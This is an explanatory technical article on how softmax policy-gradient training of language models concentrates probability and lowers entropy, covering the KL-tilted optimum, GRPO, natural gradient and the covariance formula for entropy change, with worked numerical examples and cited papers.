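# Softmax policy-gradient dynamics and the covariance mechanism of entropy decline

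## Softmax policies, policy gradients and the tilted optimum

Softmax policy-gradient dynamics are the ways a system's choice probabilities change during reinforcement learning when those probabilities come from a softmax, a function that converts arbitrary scores into probabilities. Language models use a softmax to choose words, and developers now train them heavily by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) summarizes findings on a common side effect of this training. Accuracy on a single try improves, but the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds can fall below that of the original model. The trained model has concentrated its probability on fewer answers. The training objective requires some of this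 concentration, but it is hard to tell that part from the rest.

### From scores to answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over all tokens b. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

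The model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.36. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the rule that assigns probabilities to actions is the policy.

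It is often simpler to treat a complete answer as a single action. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. A and B are correct and C is wrong, and before training the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. This example illustrates most of the formulas below.

### Reward, advantage and the policy gradient

A reward is a number assigned to an answer. In mathematics and code, it is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. In the example, the average is 0.4, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.6 and C has an advantage of −0.4.

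REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, turns advantages into changes of the network's parameters. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, write its gradient as

∇J = E[ advantage × ∇ log π(answer) ]

where J is the expected reward and the average E runs over answers that the policy itself produces. Training therefore needs no derivative of the reward. The algorithm samples an answer, computes the direction in which the parameters would make that answer more likely, and moves along it in proportion to the advantage, or backwards if the advantage is negative. Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces its noise.

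Consider a softmax policy with one logit per answer that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A single draw of A with an advantage of 0.6 raises A's logit by 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, lowers B's by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and lowers C's by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, all times the learning rate. B's logit falls even though B is correct, because B was not the answer drawn. Averaged over many draws, B's logit rises, but by less than A's, because the average update to each answer's logit includes that answer's probability as a factor.

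The true average reward is unknown in practice, so algorithms estimate it from a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most widely used of these methods, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation:

advantage(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

When two answers in a group of eight are correct, each correct answer receives an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When only one is correct, it receives 2.65. Every token of an answer carries the same advantage. GRPO can take several steps on one batch of samples, and when it does, it clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to limit the size of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a small bias, as Petrenko and colleagues note. The leave-one-out estimator, which compares each answer with the mean of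 the others and skips the division, does not have this bias.

### Entropy per token and per answer

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The token probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83 nats. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and a policy that always picks the same token has an entropy of zero.

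For a language model, "entropy" can refer to two quantities. Training curves usually show an average over tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), for example, defines policy entropy as the mean token entropy within a response, averaged over responses and prompts. The other quantity is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *AEM* that it equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer.

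Whole-answer entropy grows with answer length, even when the average entropy per token stays the same. An answer of 500 tokens at an average of 0.05 nats per token has a whole-answer entropy of 25 nats, equal to that of a uniform choice among about 70 billion texts. If training doubles the length of answers without changing the average token entropy, the whole-answer entropy doubles, but a plot of the average token entropy stays flat. This matters for any comparison with theory, because the optimum derived below is a distribution over whole answers.

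### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Plain reward maximization gives a language model no reason to keep its variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that it unavoidably leads to a degenerate distribution. The standard remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

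KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ref(y) )

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example, the policy with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0 is always correct and has a divergence from the reference of log 2.5, or 0.92. The policy that puts all its probability on A is also always correct, but its divergence is larger, at log(1/0.3), or 1.20.

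The KL-regularized objective is then

J(π) = E[R] − β KL(π ‖ ref)

with β (beta) setting the strength of the penalty. To find its maximum, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) treats each answer's probability as a free variable, adds a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the sum at one, and sets the derivative to zero:

R(y) − β( log(π(y)/ref(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

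Solving for the logarithm gives log π(y) = log ref(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, and hence

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted optimum: the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential in the reward.

A second route, which Dymetman (2026) takes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, needs no calculus and yields more. Taking logarithms of the last formula gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in the objective makes the reference model cancel out:

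J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Since the divergence cannot be negative, no policy scores above β log Z, and only π* reaches it. Every other policy scores lower by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). The formula also implies that at π*, the reward minus β log(π(y)/ref(y)) is the same for every answer. With β = 0.5, this value is 0.634 for A, B and C. This equality is a test for the optimum, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) builds it into a training loss.

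A policy can lose most of its variety and still score very close to the maximum of the objective. At β = 0.1, the best attainable score in the example is 0.908, and a policy that always answers A scores 0.880, so losing B altogether lowers the score by less than 0.03. At β = 0.001, it lowers the score by about 0.0003.

A language model generates one token at a time, so the optimum can also be written as a tilt of the reference model's next-token distribution at each step. In this form, a soft value replaces the reward. It is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over continuations sampled from the reference model. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, this amounts to weighting each token by the reference model's chance of reaching a correct answer from there. If two opening tokens each have reference probability 0.5 and lead to success 60% and 20% of the time, the optimal policy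 gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

The whole-answer formula assumes that the policy controls everything random in the answer. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample with one forced action followed by a fair coin that decides the reward. No policy can get an average reward above one half, yet the formula would raise the coin's probability of success. Models that call unpredictable tools need the token-level version, with the environment's probabilities left unchanged.

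### Preserved ratios and the limit of small β

Dividing the optimum's probability for one answer by its probability for another removes Z:

π*(y1) / π*(y2) = ( ref(y1) / ref(y2) ) × exp( (R(y1) − R(y2)) / β )

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is one. Two equally rewarded answers therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, a property that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In the example A stays three times as likely as B:

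| Policy | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Ratio A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 | 3 | 1.01 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 0.169 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 3 | 0.56 |

The entropy at the optimum first rises above the reference model's and then falls below it. A drop in entropy during training therefore does not prove that anything has gone wrong.

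When two answers have unequal rewards, however, the optimum changes the ratio of their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies this ratio by more than 10^43. With graded rewards and a weak penalty, the optimum itself puts almost all its probability on the top-scoring answers.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum converges to what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers and renormalized. For general rewards, the limit keeps only the answers with the highest reward, in their reference proportions. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add that the limit is deterministic exactly when a single answer has the highest reward.

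When β = 0, every policy that is always correct earns the same score, whether it spreads over all the correct answers or always repeats one of them, so the filtered model is only one of infinitely many optima. This matters in practice because a number of recent training recipes drop the KL penalty, as Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) report in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. The filtered model is still a natural yardstick for these recipes because it is the always-correct policy closest to the reference, but a policy can differ from it and still maximize the training objective.

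### More concentrated than the optimum

A trained policy is more concentrated than the tilted optimum when it puts more of its probability on fewer answers than π* does. Comparing the two entropies can reveal this, if the entropy of π* can be computed. The preserved ratio is a more direct test because it requires neither Z nor β. If training moved the example to 0.97 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C, the ratio of A to B would rise from 3 to 48.5, which no value of β can produce.

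GX-Chen and colleagues would first look for the cause of lost diversity in the objective. If the reference model favours one correct answer over another by 99 to 1, the optimum does too, so even a perfect optimizer would return a policy with little variety. They are right that this happens, so low diversity alone is weak evidence about training dynamics. But the objective cannot explain why the ratio between two correct answers would change during training.

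The ratio may move because the policy class cannot represent the optimum. In Dymetman's toy case, a sequence of three symbols is correct when the first symbol equals the last, but the policy sees only the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, exact gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on one of the nine correct sequences, although other policies in the same class came much closer to the filtered model. The usual description of this direction of the KL divergence as "mode-seeking" applies to restricted classes like this one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that minimizing the same divergence recovers the true mixture in a model with two modes that the learner can represent.

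The optimization path is a second candidate, and a more interesting one here. When Dymetman enlarged the policy class until it contained the target, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The calculation enumerated all 27 sequences, so it had no sampling noise. The model is very small, and Dymetman did not pursue the point, but the result shows that gradient ascent can miss the optimum even with a correct objective and a sufficient policy class.

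Real training introduces other possible causes. Each update uses only a few sampled answers. Jia and colleagues caution that, with normalized advantages and clipping, the updates do not necessarily target π* at all. GRPO's penalty may also in effect have estimated the KL divergence in the opposite direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward itself, a constant pressure that the KL term only opposes.

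The evidence on these causes comes from theory, simulation and training runs. Exact theory describes gradients without noise, mostly for policies in which every action has its own logit, a condition no language model meets. Theory and simulation with sampled gradients add the effects of sampling noise. In training runs, researchers have measured entropy alongside the covariance between log-probability and advantage, and have altered that covariance to see whether entropy and accuracy change. Comparing trained policies with the tilted optimum addresses the question most directly, but this is hard because nobody can list all the answers a language model might give.

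## What exact gradients do: likely actions are reinforced faster

Exact gradients contain no sampling noise, so any excess concentration they produce must come from the update rule. Most of the theory is about tabular policies, an idealized case in which every action in every state has its own logit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this setting is limiting, but consider it a necessary first step.

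### The push on each logit

Take a single state, and let J be the expected reward, Σ π(b) r(b). Raising the logit of action a slightly raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

The last bracket is the advantage A(a). With a step size η, the update is therefore

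Δz(a) = η × π(a) × A(a)

The gradient for a logit includes the action's probability because the logit of a rare action has little effect on the expected reward. Adding 0.1 to an action's logit raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.525, but from 0.01 to only 0.011. The gradient points in the direction that improves the expected reward most per unit of logit movement, so it moves the logits of likely actions more.

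When a task has several steps, the formula also multiplies each logit's update by how often the policy visits the state (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*). Suppose a model opens its answer with X 90% of the time and with Y 10% of the time, and after either opening picks the correct next token half the time. The correct token has an advantage of 0.5 in both places, but its logit rises by 0.225η after X and by only 0.025η after Y. Answers that open with X soon succeed more often than those that open with Y, so X gains a positive advantage.

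A likely action's logit can even grow faster than a better action's. Mei and colleagues study three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the gradients for the first two logits are 0.0085 and 0.0376, so the second-best action's logit grows more than four times as fast as the best action's. With exact gradients, the policy still converges to the best action, though this can take very long.

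### Natural gradient leaves the probability out

The ordinary gradient measures a step by how far the logits move. Natural policy gradient instead uses how much the policy's probabilities change, so changing a rare action's logit counts as a small step. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F. For a softmax over separate logits, F has π(a)(1 − π(a)) on the diagonal and −π(a)π(b) elsewhere.

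Multiplying F by the list of advantages gives π(a)A(a) − π(a) Σ π(b)A(b) for each action. The sum is zero, because advantages average to zero under the policy, and what remains is the ordinary gradient. The inverse (strictly, a pseudoinverse) therefore turns the ordinary gradient back into the advantages:

Δz(a) = η × A(a)

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is the classical multiplicative weights algorithm, and that the factor for how often the policy visits a state also cancels. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) draws the same contrast using evolutionary game theory. In replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of a population grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. They showed that softmax policy gradient has an additional factor of the action's probability, and removed it by skipping the part of the gradient that passes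 through the softmax.

For a single choice with fixed rewards, natural gradient has a close connection to the tilted optimum. Each update adds η(r(a) − J) to the logit, and J cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every action. After n steps from a reference model, the policy is

π(a) = ref(a) × exp(ηn × r(a)) / Z

This is the tilted optimum with β = 1/(ηn). As training goes on, β falls and natural gradient moves through the tilted optima, even though the objective contains no KL penalty. Its policy is therefore never more concentrated than the tilted optimum of equal accuracy.

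The probability ratios between equally rewarded answers also stay the same in token-by-token generation, if the policy is tabular and the steps are very small. The advantages of an answer's tokens then add up to the answer's reward minus the average reward, so two equally rewarded answers gain log-probability at the same rate.

In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) proved a weaker guarantee under more realistic conditions. Their algorithm estimates the advantages from a single run through the environment, and its update equals natural gradient in the tabular case. With high probability, its policy stays within a fixed KL distance of the highest-entropy optimal policy, which chooses uniformly among the best actions. They note that this distance has no upper limit for softmax policies in general.

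The natural gradient is harder to estimate from samples than the ordinary gradient. An algorithm that samples one action must divide that action's advantage by its probability to get the right average, so it multiplies the advantage of an action with probability 0.001 by 1,000. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, identified this division as the reason the replicator form has a higher variance. In the ordinary gradient, the probability factor that favours likely actions cancels the division, which keeps the update steady.

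### Two correct answers, one likelier than the other

A small example, calculated from the update rules and not taken from a published experiment, shows how much the two rules differ. Suppose a policy chooses among answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A and B are correct, so the expected reward is 0.8.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
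| Advantage | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Logit change, policy gradient (× η) | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Logit change, natural gradient (× η) | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Probability change, policy gradient (× η, small steps) | 0.043 | −0.002 | −0.042 |
| Probability change, natural gradient (× η, small steps) | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

Under policy gradient, B loses probability from the first step, although it is correct and its logit rises. An action's probability grows only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. That average is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.048, and B's logit rises by only 0.04.

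For two actions a and b with the same advantage A, the logarithm of their probability ratio changes at the rate

(π(a) − π(b)) × A

When the advantage A is positive, the more likely action extends its lead. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a correct answer is one minus the pass rate, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives the drift in this form. When A is negative, the more likely action is pushed down faster, so two equally wrong answers move towards equal probabilities. Two correct answers that start with exactly equal probabilities stay equal under exact gradients, but sampling noise can break the tie.

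How large can the ratio get? In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, a conserved quantity gives the answer. The quantity exp(−z(A)) falls at the rate exp(−z(A)) × π(A) × 0.2 at the start, and in general with the current advantage in place of 0.2. Since π(A) is exp(z(A)) divided by the softmax's denominator, the two exponentials cancel and the rate is the advantage divided by the denominator. The rate for B is the same, so the difference

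exp(−z(B)) − exp(−z(A))

never changes. Take log 3, 0 and 0 as the starting logits of A, B and C. The difference is then 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. It follows that exp(−z(B)) always stays above 2/3, so B's logit can never rise beyond log 1.5, or about 0.41, however long training lasts. A's logit has no such ceiling.

The ratio of A to B grows without bound. The sum of the three logits is also constant, so the ratio determines all three. If the ratio settled at a finite value, C would keep a positive probability, A and B would keep positive advantages, and the ratio would still be rising. But the growth slows because the advantage of A and B equals C's remaining probability. For a large ratio r, that probability is about 8/(9r²), and r grows roughly as 4/3 times the square root of training time (the number of steps times η).

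| Training time | A | B | C | Ratio A to B | Entropy | Entropy of the tilted optimum at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4.5 | 0.724 | 0.181 | 0.095 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 52 | 0.899 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 221 | 0.950 | 0.048 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

When accuracy reaches 98.9% under policy gradient, A is ten times as likely as B. The tilted optimum with the same accuracy has β ≈ 0.32 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.742, 0.247 and 0.011. Policy gradient has cut B's probability by more than half, while the optimum raises it. At this accuracy, policy gradient has lower entropy than the optimum (0.36 nats compared with 0.62) and a larger KL divergence from the starting policy (0.26 compared with 0.18).

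So exact gradients alone can make a policy more concentrated than the tilted optimum. In this example, the ratio has only risen from 3 to 4 by the time accuracy reaches 90.5%, and most of the concentration comes later, when there is little accuracy left to gain. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) proves its convergence rate only for problems with a unique optimal policy because of the same behaviour. With more than one optimal action, the optimization may commit to one at the expense of another.

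GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a single prompt, with large groups and no clipping, this multiplies all three logit changes by the same number, so the policy passes through the same values in the table, but faster. At 98.9% accuracy the standard deviation is about 0.10, which makes the steps almost ten times as large. From then on, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to training time rather than to its square root.

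A KL penalty subtracts β log(π(a)/ref(a)) from each action's reward. This term is zero at the reference model, so the first step is the same as without the penalty. As A gains on B, the penalty reduces A's advantage relative to B's. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradients reach the optimum of an entropy-regularized objective. For a single choice, the KL-regularized objective is the entropy-regularized one with β log ref(a) added to each reward, so the result carries over. With a penalty, excess concentration under exact tabular gradients is therefore temporary, but it can last a long time if β is small. Where the ratio in the table is 10, a penalty with β = 0.001 would cancel only about 2.5% of the drift, and stopping the drift there would take a β of about 0.04.

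### Rare tokens have large gradients

Several papers on language models seem to contradict this. In *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Li (2025) calculated how a single sampled action changes the logits. The logit of the sampled action c changes by η(1 − π(c))A, and the logit of every other action o changes by −ηπ(o)A. The change to the sampled action's logit is largest when that action is rare, and Li concludes that rarely chosen actions receive larger updates and are learned rapidly.

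That is true of each draw, but the policy seldom draws rare actions. The example shows how the draws combine (all changes are multiplied by η):

| Answer drawn | How often | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| B | 20% | −0.12 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| C | 20% | +0.48 | +0.16 | −0.64 |
| Average | | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.16 |

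Drawing B raises B's logit by 0.16, twice as much as drawing A raises A's. But the policy draws A three times as often, and each of those draws lowers B's logit. The average change in each logit is exactly the action's probability times its advantage, and *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves this for any softmax policy.

Penalising a wrong answer also favours the likelier correct answer. When the algorithm draws C and lowers its logit, it raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so A gains three times as much as B. These draws account for most of A's average gain, 0.096 out of 0.12.

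In language models, rare tokens produce large gradients. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the size of the gradient from one token, at any layer of the network, lies between two bounds proportional to one minus the token's probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with probabilities below 0.2 produce a gradient about four times as long as the full gradient, while tokens above 0.8 produce one that is half as long as the full gradient. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, examined one training step and found that rare tokens accounted for most of the total gradient size, although the model seldom sampled them.

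Arithmetic explains part of that last finding. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.95, many rare tokens share the other 0.05, and all draws have advantages of similar size. The common token contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to the average gradient size. The rare tokens together contribute almost 0.05, so about half of the total comes from one draw in twenty. Positions where no token is likely add only to the rare tokens' share, which can take it above half. But this total measures how much the logits move, regardless of which action gains. For example, penalizing a rare wrong token produces a large gradient that mostly benefits the likely tokens.

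The Qwen team also found that the tokens whose log-probability rose most during training were unlikely both before and after it. This is also consistent with the tabular rule. A probability of 0.9 can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, while a probability of 0.01 can grow a hundredfold. The rule also compares actions with equal advantages, so a rare token that is much better than the alternatives can still rise steeply. Such tokens appear to matter for learning. In the Qwen team's experiments, even mildly filtering the least likely tokens out of the training samples reduced performance substantially.

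### What the tabular assumption leaves out

In a real network, all the logits depend on the same weights, so an update for one answer changes the probabilities of many others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of training on answer y to problem x on the log-probability of answer y' to problem x' as

Δ log π(y' | x') ≈ η × K × A(x, y)

where K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. It is positive if the same weight changes make both answers likelier. In a tabular policy, K is zero whenever the two answers share no state. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems and estimated this effect on correct answers that the base model had written. As training progressed, the updates increasingly lowered the probabilities of these answers, a loss that the tabular formula for a single prompt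 cannot describe.

Li, Pandey and Chen isolated the effect of sharing in a model small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each. For each problem, the grader gave a reward of 1 to both the correct answer and one particular wrong answer, so the tilted optimum would have kept the ratio of their probabilities. Before training, the rewarded wrong answer held an average of 12.8% of the two answers' combined probability.

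When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at an average of 16% across ten runs, with a range of 2% to 56%. Li and colleagues explain that, because the weights are shared, training on a problem where an answer is rejected makes that answer less likely on every problem, and training on a problem where it is accepted makes it more likely. In a control with separate parameters for every problem, the number of problems on which the answer was accepted made almost no difference. The control still drifted away from the tilted optimum's ratio, as the tabular theory predicts. Sharing weights can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse the drift.

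Parameter sharing also weakens the link between a token's advantage and the change in its probability. Yang and colleagues examined one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Slightly fewer than half of the tokens with positive advantages and probabilities above 0.75 became more likely. Updating only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating only on tokens with probabilities above 0.75. The tabular rule describes the direct push on a logit, and in this step the indirect pushes through shared parameters were often stronger.

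Guarantees proved for tabular policies can fail when parameters are shared. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) proves that a modified policy gradient always finds the best tabular policy, then constructs a case with shared parameters in which it can get stuck. The method still worked well with a neural network on an image-classification task, so the counterexample does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

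The size of the drift in the example depends on the optimizer as well as on the softmax. The formulas assume plain gradient steps, but Li and colleagues ran most of their experiments with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In a tabular policy, Adam's first step would raise the logits of A and B by the same amount, because it divides the gradients 0.12 and 0.04 by their own sizes, so the likelier answer would lose its advantage in that step. This does not carry over directly to language models, because a network's weights are not logits.

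## The entropy formula: why entropy change follows a covariance

In the example with two correct answers, policy gradient lowered the entropy from 0.95 to 0.21 nats. A short formula gives the rate of entropy change at any moment. Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of likely actions relative to those of unlikely ones, and rises when the update does the reverse.

### Deriving the covariance

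The entropy in one context is a function of the logits there. When the logits move a little, the entropy changes by roughly the sum of each logit's change times the slope of the entropy in that logit:

ΔH ≈ Σ (∂H/∂z(a)) × Δz(a)

The slope follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −Σ π(b) log π(b) with respect to π(b) is −(log π(b) + 1). Multiplying it by the rate at which each probability responds to z(a), as in the gradient of the expected reward, and adding up gives

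∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a)(log π(a) + 1) + π(a) Σ π(b)(log π(b) + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, so the ones cancel:

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a)(log π(a) + H)

Under the policy, log π averages −H, so the last bracket measures how far an action's log-probability lies above the average. With L(a) as shorthand for this bracket,

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) L(a) Δz(a) = −Cov(log π, Δz)

A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Here only L is a deviation, but subtracting the mean from Δz would change nothing because L averages to zero. Shifting all logits equally therefore doesn't affect the result, as expected, since it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) explicitly removes this common shift before deriving the same expression.

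*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of entropy decline on this formula and credits the result to Jiacai Liu (2025). *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it in much the same steps.

Cui and colleagues state the result for tabular policies, but the derivation does not use that assumption. The entropy in a context depends only on the logits there, so the formula holds for a large network and for any optimizer, provided that Δz is the actual change in the logits and is small. The tabular assumption is needed only when a theoretical update rule replaces the actual Δz.

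### Policy gradient and natural gradient give different formulas

In a tabular policy, policy gradient changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a), and natural gradient changes it by ηA(a). Putting these into the covariance gives

policy gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π × A)

natural gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

Cui and colleagues give both formulas and credit the natural-gradient result to Liu. The natural-gradient formula is easier to put into words, since it means that entropy falls when more likely actions tend to have higher advantages. Later papers often quote it for GRPO and similar algorithms, which do not use natural gradient. The confusion is already present in the abstract by Cui and colleagues, which describes the logit change under policy-gradient-like algorithms as proportional to the advantage, without the probability factor, although their theorem includes it. *Revisiting Entropy in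 Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also summarizes the theory as a covariance between log-probabilities and advantages, and then gives both formulas. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) correctly labels the shorter formula as the natural-gradient case.

Small examples show how much the missing factor matters. These are calculations from the formulas, with entropy changes in multiples of η:

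| Probabilities of A, B, C | Rewards | Policy gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.047 | −0.132 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | +0.047 | +0.132 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 | +0.017 | −0.011 |

The top row is the familiar case in which A and B are correct. The entropy is 0.950, so L is 0.439 for A and −0.659 for B and C. Policy gradient changes the three logits by 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16 (times η), and the formula gives

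ΔH ≈ −η(0.6 × 0.439 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.659 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.659 × 0.16) = −0.047η

Raising A's logit and lowering C's both reduce the entropy. Raising B's logit increases it slightly.

In the bottom row, the two formulas give entropy changes of opposite sign. Only B is correct, and it is slightly less likely than A. Policy gradient mostly moves probability from A to B, which brings the two closer together, and barely changes the logit of the rare answer C. Natural gradient lowers the logits of A and C by the same amount. C then loses 40% of its probability per unit of η, and this reduces entropy more than the more even split between A and B increases it. Measuring Cov(log π, A) in a run that uses ordinary policy gradient can therefore give the wrong sign for the entropy change, even with exact advantages and tiny steps.

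### How much of the decline is excess concentration?

A positive covariance does not show that a policy is becoming more concentrated than the tilted optimum. The objective is meant to move probability from wrong answers to correct ones, and this can also lower entropy. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* offers a way to separate the two effects by splitting the covariance exactly into a part within each group of tokens and a part for probability that moves between groups.

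We can apply this split to the top row by grouping the answers by correctness. A and B form the correct group, with a combined probability of 0.8, and C is alone in the wrong group. Under natural gradient, A and B receive the same logit change, so the covariance within their group is zero and the entire decline of 0.132η comes from probability leaving C. Under policy gradient, 0.034η of the decline comes from probability leaving C, and the other 0.013η comes from A's growing lead over B. More than a quarter of the decline therefore comes from a change in the ratio of A to B, which the tilted optimum would have preserved because the two answers are equally rewarded.

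Policy gradient loses less entropy per step in this example only because its steps are smaller. For each percentage point of accuracy gained, policy gradient loses about 0.011 nats of entropy, compared with about 0.008 for natural gradient.

### Entropy can also rise

In the middle row of the table, only B is correct. The advantages of A, B and C are −0.2, 0.8 and −0.2, and policy gradient changes the logits by −0.12, 0.16 and −0.04. Entropy rises by 0.047η, exactly as much as it fell in the top row. B and C have the same probability, so swapping their names does not affect the entropy. After the swap, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, which is one minus the rewards in the top row. Every advantage therefore has the opposite sign from the top row, and so does the entropy change.

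The formula therefore implies that entropy falls when the model already gives higher probability to higher-reward outputs, but not that it must always fall during training. Petrenko and colleagues make this point about RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the leave-one-out estimator. RLOO draws fresh samples for every update, yet it still loses entropy if the base model's probabilities already match the reward well.

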